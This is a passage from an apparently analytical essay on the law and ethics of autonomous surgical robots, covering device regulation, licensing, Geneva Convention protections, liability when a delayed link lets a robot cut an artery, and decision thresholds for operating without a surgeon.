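The EU's separate medical device regulation has no matching exclusion for military use, though national authorities can authorize a device that has not been assessed if doing so is in the interest of public health or patient safety. The regulation puts treatment devices in the highest risk class if their own diagnosis largely determines how they treat the patient, and gives automated defibrillators as an example. A robot that found a bleed and decided how to treat it would probably belong in the same class. DARPA has compared MASH with a defibrillator, which in Europe would imply the strictest review.

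### Licenses across borders

American states generally regulate medicine according to where the patient is. A surgeon in Florida who operates on a patient in Georgia therefore usually needs a Georgia license, as well as permission from the patient's hospital. An agreement among more than 40 states speeds up getting additional licenses, but surgeons still need them. The Florida trial didn't raise this issue because both hospitals were in the same state. Military doctors need a license from only one state, because federal law lets them use it anywhere on official duty.

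By contrast, EU law on cross-border care treats telemedicine as taking place where the provider is established. It isn't clear how well this rule fits an operation in which the patient, the robot and half the team are in another country. Regulators and surgeons are still working out such questions. The agenda for a 2026 panel of the Society of Robotic Surgery (2026) includes the question of which parts of telesurgery are device issues and which concern infrastructure, licensing, payment or liability.

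No state licenses a robot as a surgeon. Lee and colleagues note a concern that robots at Levels 4 and 5 might count as practicing medicine, which is largely outside the FDA's authority.

### The Geneva Conventions and an unattended robot

The Geneva Conventions protect the wounded, people who do only medical work, and medical units with their equipment. An enemy may attack them only if they are used for harmful acts outside their humanitarian role, and must normally give a warning first.

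A robot can't be medical personnel, because the term covers people, but it can be medical equipment. At a staffed Role 1 post, it shares the post's protection. Its protection is less certain when it is alone in a bunker with a patient. The treaties describe medical units by their purpose and don't expressly require staff to be present, so the better reading is that the robot would be protected. The patient would be protected in any case.

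A robot's legal protection from attack depends on what it is doing. A humanoid robot would be a lawful target while carrying ammunition, and an enemy watching from a drone might not know if it was assisting a surgeon later that day. A relay aircraft or satellite terminal that guides attack drones can also be a military target, even while a surgeon is using it to communicate with the robot.

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids hospital ships to use secret codes for their communications, to prevent spying. Read literally, the ban could cover the end-to-end encryption that Fong and colleagues recommend for telesurgery. The legal and naval experts who drew up the San Remo Manual in 1994 thought hospital ships should be allowed to use encryption, but the manual isn't binding. The ban doesn't apply to the sick bay of an ordinary warship.

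The treaties also limit who can take part in trials. The Conventions ban biological experiments on the wounded, and a 1977 protocol, which the United States hasn't ratified, bans medical experiments on captured people even if they consent. An army could treat wounded prisoners with an established robot but shouldn't test a new one on them.

### An artery cut during a delay

Suppose a robot is sealing vessels in a patient at a rural American hospital while a surgeon supervises from another city. The software misjudges the anatomy and sends the instrument toward an artery 20 millimeters away. At 20 millimeters per second, the instrument will reach the artery in one second.

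The surgeon needs half a second to react. With the usual round-trip delay of 0.2 seconds, her command would stop the instrument after 0.7 seconds, 6 millimeters short of the artery. But the link has slowed, and the round-trip delay is now 1.5 seconds. Her command takes effect after two seconds, one second after the instrument reaches the artery.

**The surgeon** would answer for anything a reasonably careful surgeon would have done differently. Taking half a second to react isn't negligent. Approving a plan that ran too close to the artery might be, and so might continuing after the console had warned her about the delay. A court would therefore ask when the warning appeared and whether she had time to pause the robot before it went wrong.

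**The hospital** is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American surgeons are independent contractors. It would also be liable for its own failures, such as not testing the link or having nobody present who could open the abdomen. Telesurgery may involve two hospitals, each with a reason to blame the other. They could at least agree in advance on who checks the link and who can cancel the operation.

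**The manufacturer** has the hardest case to defend. The robot could have measured the delay and slowed down. To stop within a given distance, it has to obey:

maximum speed = distance to the artery / (round-trip delay + reaction time)

With the usual delay, the maximum speed is 20 / 0.7, or about 29 millimeters per second. With the longer delay, it is 20 / 2, or 10 millimeters per second, half the robot's actual speed. The rule needs a safety margin and an accurate estimate of where the artery is, which this robot didn't have. Even without that estimate, the robot could have stopped whenever the delay passed a fixed limit. The patient's lawyers would argue that the design was defective because the robot kept its speed when nobody could stop it in time.

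The manufacturer might also have failed to give adequate warnings. In 2017, Washington State's supreme court held that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital about the dangers of the da Vinci it had bought, even if Intuitive had warned the surgeon.

In the United States, premarket approval has shielded manufacturers from many claims under state law since a 2008 Supreme Court decision, while 510(k) clearance gives much less protection. If greater autonomy means a robot needs premarket approval, the FDA will examine it more strictly, but an injured patient may find it harder to sue its maker. New EU rules, for products sold from December 9, 2026, should make it easier for patients to sue. They treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove.

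**The network operator** would probably owe the patient little, because its contract is with the hospital and usually limits what it must pay for a poor connection. If the operator had promised a maximum delay, the hospital might recover some money. An ordinary internet connection may come with no such promise.

If the same injury happens to an American soldier at Role 1, the soldier can't sue **the armed force**, because *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, bars service members from suing the government for injuries connected with their service. The rule covers medical mistakes. In one of the cases the court decided together in *Feres*, an army surgeon had allegedly left a towel in a soldier's abdomen. A separate law protects military doctors from personal lawsuits.

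A change in the law in late 2019 lets service members claim compensation from the Defense Department for malpractice at its permanent hospitals and clinics, but not at aid stations, on ships or in deployed units. If the supervising surgeon was at a large military hospital when she approved the bad plan, the soldier could argue that the malpractice happened there. His eligibility might depend on whether the mistake occurred at the surgeon's end of the link or the robot's.

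He would also have trouble suing the manufacturer. A military contractor has a defense if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. If enemy jamming caused the delay, there may be nobody he can realistically sue. He could still receive disability benefits, which don't depend on proving fault. British service members have been able to sue their government since 1987, but the courts shield many combat decisions from liability.

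### Blame for what a supervisor could not control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the surgeon's position a "moral crumple zone." Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human who had little control over an automated system can take the blame and so protect the company that designed it.

The surgeon with the slow link fits this description. She was formally in charge, her name is on the approval, and she pressed the button after the artery was cut. Current clearances add to the problem. Lee and colleagues observe that the FDA relies on the surgeon as the ultimate decision-maker for Level 2 and 3 robots, and they doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous ones.

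One reply is that negligence law already holds the supervising surgeon only to what a careful surgeon could have done. She also accepted the role and could have refused it. If no person taking part in the operation were responsible, nobody would have as strong a reason to insist on a better communications link, keep up their skills or cancel a doubtful case.

Both sides can cite a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, a distraction she could have avoided, but they also criticized Uber's safety practices.

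The reply works for the decisions the surgeon made before the robot moved, but it is much weaker for the one second in which the artery could have been saved. Even a surgeon who did nothing wrong may spend years in a lawsuit. If an insurer settles on her behalf, the payment is generally recorded under her name in a national database that hospitals check.

Britain divides responsibility more clearly for self-driving cars. Under a 2024 law, the person in the driver's seat is immune from many driving offenses while an authorized system is driving, and an authorized company is responsible for how the car behaves. The driver must still respond to a proper request to take over. A similar rule for surgery could make the manufacturer responsible for the robot's autonomous movements, and the surgeon responsible for choosing the patient, approving the plan and responding to warnings when she had time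 to act.

Such a rule would require the robot's log to show both when the camera took each picture and when the picture reached the surgeon's screen. Otherwise, she would appear to have watched the instrument approach the artery for two seconds before it stopped.

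## Whether a robot may operate when no surgeon can be reached

Suppose the soldier hit by a fragment below the ribs arrives at a Role 1 post at dusk. He is pale, his pulse is fast and his abdomen is tender. The medic suspects internal bleeding but can't tell that the liver is torn. Drones are watching the road, so the soldier won't reach a surgeon for at least a day, and jamming has cut the communications link. Suppose also that the post has a robot of the kind DARPA wants, which has stopped bleeding in pigs but has never operated on a person. Nobody has built such a robot yet, but an army that had one would need to decide beforehand whether the medic may switch it on.

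The argument for using it has four premises:

1. He will die without an operation.
2. The robot improves his chances.
3. Nobody at the post can do anything better for him.
4. He would agree to it.

If all four are true, leaving the robot off would be hard to defend. *Quality of care*, which is about health systems in poorer countries, reports that some people think, more generally, that less effective care is ethically acceptable when the alternative is no care.

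Others would rule the robot out from the start. *At the cutting edge*, a 2025 paper on autonomous surgery, calls for arrangements that let a surgical team take over if the robot fails. A gynecologist interviewed for *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* said that a robot should never make critical clinical decisions without a physician's approval. At this post, either rule would leave the soldier without surgery. Both rules make more sense in a hospital, where a surgeon is available.

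### Would he die without an operation?

The medic can't be sure that a casualty needs surgery. DARPA says that diagnosis at Role 1 relies mostly on physical examination, with an occasional handheld ultrasound. Even surgeons with better equipment are often wrong. Walker, Bozzay and colleagues (2024), in *Non-therapeutic laparotomies in military trauma (2009–2014)*, studied 244 American casualties whose abdomens surgeons had opened because they suspected an injury. In 41 of them, or 16.8 percent, the surgeons found nothing significant to repair. In an earlier American study, the share was 32 percent of 1,273 operations. A suspicious CT scan had been a reason for operating in about half of the 41 cases, so even a CT scanner wouldn't make the medic certain.

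Some injuries that need repair also don't cause lethal bleeding. The most common injuries were to the colon and small bowel, which can kill through infection, but usually more slowly than bleeding does. The surgeons found 41 injured livers, 50 injured spleens and 16 patients with damage to a major abdominal vessel. Even if these were all different patients, and all would have died within a day, they would make up only 107 of the 244, or 44 percent. The share among casualties at Role 1 could be higher, because the study included only people who survived long enough to reach the United States. Still, the first premise should be that he *may* die without an operation.

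### Would the robot improve his chances?

Success in animals is a weak guide to success in patients, as the aortic balloon shows. *Endovascular resuscitation* (Adams, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the balloon raised blood pressure and survival in bleeding animals. But the largest analysis of its use in patients, which combined 11 observational studies and 5,866 people, found no benefit. In the only randomized trial, conducted in Britain, more patients died with the balloon than without it.

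Adams and colleagues think the trial partly measured doctors' inexperience with the balloon. Most of the hospitals had never used it. Doctors inflated it in only 19 of the 46 patients assigned to it, and took a median of 32 minutes, while teams elsewhere have needed less than 15. *The end of balloons?* also defends the technique, but acknowledges that its authors may be biased by their research on it.

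Their defense is a bad sign for the robot. The medic would also be using an unfamiliar device, on a patient whose bleeding has no obvious source, and with far less help than a British trauma center has. But the patients in the trial who didn't get the balloon still had surgeons. The soldier has none, so a mediocre treatment could help him more.

The robot would also leave any holes in the soldier's bowel for a surgeon to repair later. That surgeon will want to know which vessels the robot closed and what it left inside the patient. DARPA allows the MASH systems to produce a medical record for the next hospital but doesn't require them to. Such a record should be required for any robot that operates without a surgeon.

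### Surgery by people who are not surgeons

The medic can give blood, keep the soldier warm and watch him. *Novel approaches to point of injury care utilising robotic and autonomous systems*, from a military health journal, proposes decision-support software that runs on the medic's own equipment, so that it keeps working when the link is down. Neither the medic nor the software can repair a liver, but the robot should be compared with this care rather than with no care.

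A person with some surgical training might be a better alternative to a robot operating without a surgeon. In Malawi, clinical officers, who aren't doctors, train for three years and then do a year's internship. *Postoperative outcome of caesarean sections and other major emergency obstetric surgery* (Chilopora, Pereira and colleagues, 2007) covers 2,131 operations at 38 hospitals over three months. Clinical officers did 88 percent of them, including 59 of the 66 repairs of a ruptured uterus, which can bleed heavily into the abdomen. Their patients did about as well as the doctors' patients. Of the clinical officers' patients, 1.2 percent died, compared with 0.4 percent of the doctors', but only one of the doctors' patients died, so the difference may be due to chance.

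The evidence is similar for hernias. *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* cites a study of one Tanzanian region where non-physicians did 81 percent of emergency hernia repairs, with no significant difference in deaths or complications. *Outcomes after elective inguinal hernia repair with mesh performed by associate clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that followed 229 men randomly assigned to an associate clinician or a doctor. Within five years, hernias returned in two of the clinicians' 115 patients and eight of the doctors' 114. The clinicians had three years of surgical training and the doctors had no formal surgical training, so the trial suggests that surgical practice matters more than a medical degree.

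These were planned operations on fairly healthy men, mostly under local anesthetic, and in a caesarean section the operator knows in advance what to operate on. Chilopora and colleagues also didn't test whether clinical officers were as good as doctors at deciding who needed surgery, which would be one of the robot's hardest tasks too. But unlike the robot in this example, which has never operated on a patient, people trained this way have operated on thousands.

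Combat medics have much less training. In *Telemedicine-Guided Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy Performed by Combat Medics*, Stark, Borger van der Burg and colleagues (2023) gave nine of them a short lecture, then had each cut open a cadaver's lower leg to relieve pressure in the muscles. Surgeons guided six of the medics through a headset, and the other three worked alone. The typical overall score was 3 out of 5, or "competent," with or without guidance. But for adapting to unusual anatomy, the medics who worked alone scored 1 and the guided medics scored 3. The surgeons also thought the medics who worked alone damaged more tissue. The guiding surgeons scored the medics they had helped, which may have raised the guided medics' scores. If the link failed, the soldier's medic would also have to work alone, and in an abdomen full of blood.

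The third premise is therefore probably true on the night itself, though it may have been false three years earlier, when the army could have started training someone.

### How sure the medic must be

Doctors have had a formula for treating under uncertainty since 1975. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits it to Pauker and Kassirer and applies it to rural Burkina Faso, where tests are scarce. For the soldier, it needs three quantities:

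- *p* is the probability that he has a bleed that will kill him before he reaches a surgeon.
- *B* is the benefit of needed surgery: how much the robot raises his chance of survival if he has such a bleed.
- *H* is the harm of needless surgery: how much the robot lowers his chance of survival if he doesn't.

On average, using the robot changes his chance of survival by *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. This is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

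*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*). They warn against counting an outcome twice. Here *p* is already the probability of a bleed that would kill him. If *p* covered any bleed, *B* would have to be smaller, because some bleeds stop by themselves. Allowing for those bleeds in both *p* and *B* would understate the case for operating.

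Some evidence for *H* comes from Walker and colleagues' study, in which two of the 41 patients who had needless operations died (4.9 percent). About half of the 41 also had brain injuries, so the surgery may not have caused either death. None had an abdominal infection, but six had clots in deep veins and two had clots in the lungs. *Laparoscopic Exploration Converted to Laparotomy in a Case of Rectal Perforation* cites a complication rate of at least 41 percent for such operations. The 41 patients had surgeons, and most went to intensive care. At Role 1, a medic might have to manage the anesthesia, so 10 percent seems a reasonable assumption for *H*.

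There is no such evidence for *B*. Suppose the robot stops half of lethal bleeds, and 60 percent of those patients live to reach a surgeon. If all of them would otherwise have died, *B* is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. The threshold is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25 percent.

If 25 of 100 such casualties have a lethal bleed, the robot saves 7.5 of them on average and kills 7.5 of the other 75, so no lives are saved overall. If 50 have a lethal bleed, it saves 15 of them and kills 5 of the other 50.

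| Benefit if he has a lethal bleed (*B*) | Threshold if *H* is 5% | Threshold if *H* is 10% | Threshold if *H* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 14% | 25% |
| 30% | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 2% | 71% | 83% | 91% |

If the medic put the chance of a lethal bleed at 44 percent, the robot would be worth using with a *B* of 30 percent and an *H* of 10 percent, but not if *B* were also 10 percent. If the robot makes bleeding patients worse, as the balloon may have done, using it isn't justified, however certain the medic is of a lethal bleed. Tests on pigs can't show which of these cases applies.

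How much the robot must improve survival also depends on how sure the medic is. For any *p*, the robot is worth using if *B* is greater than *H*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With *H* at 10 percent, the robot must raise survival by more than 10 percentage points if the medic is 50 percent sure, but by more than about half a point if the medic is 95 percent sure. The argument that a robot is better than nothing is therefore strongest for a soldier who is plainly dying, and much weaker for one who is pale and sore but stable.

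The medic could wait half an hour and scan again. A growing pool of blood would raise *p*. But at the bleeding rate planned for DARPA's tests, the soldier would lose another half liter in that time, which would make the robot less likely to save him.

### Would he agree, and could he refuse?

If the soldier is awake and thinking clearly, the medic should ask him whether he wants the robot to operate. The medic should explain that he might survive without the operation, because at a threshold of 25 percent, as many as three out of four people the robot operated on wouldn't have needed it. The medic should also tell him that the robot has never treated a person.

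Many casualties will be too confused to consent, so the army should ask soldiers before they deploy. *At the cutting edge* says that patients need accurate information about what an autonomous robot can do, its risks and how far a human is involved. A soldier can understand this far more easily in barracks than on a stretcher. He could also say how he weighs dying from a needless operation against dying from an untreated bleed. Djulbegovic and colleagues add such a weight to their formula. If he thinks the first is twice as bad, and the medic doubles *H* to reflect this, the threshold rises from 25 to 40 percent.

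If the patient left no instructions and can't speak, the medic has to guess whether he would want the robot to operate. Most people would probably choose a small chance of survival over almost certain death, so it is fairly safe to assume he would agree when he is clearly dying, but much less safe when the diagnosis is doubtful.

A harder objection is that a soldier may not be free to refuse robotic surgery. His superiors control his career, and in some circumstances the law lets the president waive a soldier's right to refuse an emergency product. A soldier whose unit has a robot instead of a surgical team would also have very little other care available if he refused.

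Civilians with severe injuries rarely choose their treatment, and doctors treat unconscious patients without asking. This is justified for established treatments, but the first soldiers operated on by a robot with no surgeon in contact would be test subjects as well as patients, whatever the army called them. At a minimum, someone outside their chain of command should privately record whether each soldier agrees to such an operation, and their commanders shouldn't learn who refused.

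### Lower standards for remote places

Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, argue that governments may owe people medical AI when it significantly improves their care, and shouldn't restrict it unnecessarily. But they warn that poor care may be worse than none, and that people in the countryside are owed the same standard of health as people in cities. On this view, a village has a claim to a robot only if the robot improves on its current care, and the village still has a claim to care as good as the city's.

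The danger is that the robot becomes a reason never to send a surgeon. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* argues that the ethics of using AI depend on the circumstances. AI could be invaluable where a country can't afford more health workers, but something may be lost where it replaces a well-functioning workforce. A government could limit the danger by giving the robot a permit that expires, publishing its results and comparing them with those of the nearest hospital with surgeons.

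Strict rules can also be unfair. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* points out that uniform technical and reporting standards may shut out the poorly equipped clinics that would gain most from AI. It suggests giving these clinics more flexible paperwork and shared resources, but still requiring review by a clinician everywhere. An isolated robot with no link to a clinician couldn't meet that requirement.

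Most villages are less isolated than a soldier whose signal is jammed and whose ambulance is under fire. A distant surgeon can usually approve the robot's plan, or a plane can fetch the patient. A ship in a storm or a polar station in winter may be as cut off as the soldier, but such cases would be a poor reason to give a whole district an unsupervised robot.

### What the robot might replace

*Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* (McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues, 2025) objects that AI draws money and attention away from more basic needs. It uses a list by Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who worked in Haiti and Rwanda: staff, stuff, space, systems and support. The paper reports that more than half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and that one month of cloud computing can cost as much as a supply of essential medicines. It also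 describes a Google program for detecting eye disease that did very well in early tests but failed in Thai clinics, partly because of poor lighting and internet connections. A surgical robot would replace some staff but need more of almost everything else on Farmer's list.

Prince and colleagues partly agree. They don't put AI ahead of safe food and water, and they accept that a government may choose another way to get the same benefit. But they don't think a country has to meet every basic need before it invests in AI. DARPA's *Surgical Competition* goes further and promises that autonomous surgery will improve access to care in remote areas. It could, but only if the robots go to places that would otherwise have no surgeon.

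Suppose that, of ten soldiers with treatable internal bleeding, a surgical team saves eight and a robot saves three. For every ten such soldiers, a robot saves three lives at a post that no team could have reached, but five more soldiers die if the army sends it instead of a team. If *x* is the share of robots that replace a team, gains and losses balance when 3(1 − *x*) = 5*x*, or *x* = 3/8. If more than three robots in eight replaced a surgical team, the army would lose more soldiers than if it had bought no robots.

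Commanders might also take more risks. An officer who believes his wounded will get surgery may order an attack he would otherwise have delayed until the evacuation route was open. Body armor and rescue helicopters can also encourage risk-taking, and nobody concludes that armies should do without them, but armies know roughly how well they work. Until a robot has results from human patients, planners should estimate casualties as if it weren't there.

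### Choosing among several casualties

DARPA assumes that someone has selected the casualty before the robot starts, so the medic would choose who goes first. But the software then decides whether to treat that person, and an operation may take an hour. In that hour, another soldier bleeding at the rate planned for the tests would lose a liter of blood. The program's design also includes a triage rule, which classes anyone who would bleed to death within 30 minutes as "not salvageable."

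Suppose three casualties arrive together, and needless surgery would lower each one's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The last column is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

| Casualty | Chance of a lethal bleed (*p*) | Benefit if he has one (*B*) | Average gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely conscious | 90% | 10% | 8 points |
| Getting worse | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| In pain but stable | 20% | 50% | 2 points |

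A medic who always treats the sickest person first would choose the barely conscious man, while software designed to save the most lives would choose the one who is getting worse. Many doctors would make the same choice as the software in a disaster, but they could explain it to the others and answer for it afterward.

The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so neither rank nor nationality may count. Software might follow that rule more strictly than a medic whose friend is on the next stretcher. But if the software underestimates bleeding in heavier patients, for example, it will make the same mistake at every post, and a medic in a hurry is unlikely to notice the pattern.

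A mechanical engineer interviewed alongside the gynecologist suggested reducing the ethical risks with safety protocols and "controlled authorization systems." For triage, that could mean doctors approve the rule in advance, the software estimates each casualty's chances, and the medic decides and can depart from the rule. The doctors would also have to decide what the robot should do if a soldier with better chances arrives 20 minutes into an operation. It should probably finish, because stopping halfway could kill the first patient without saving the second.
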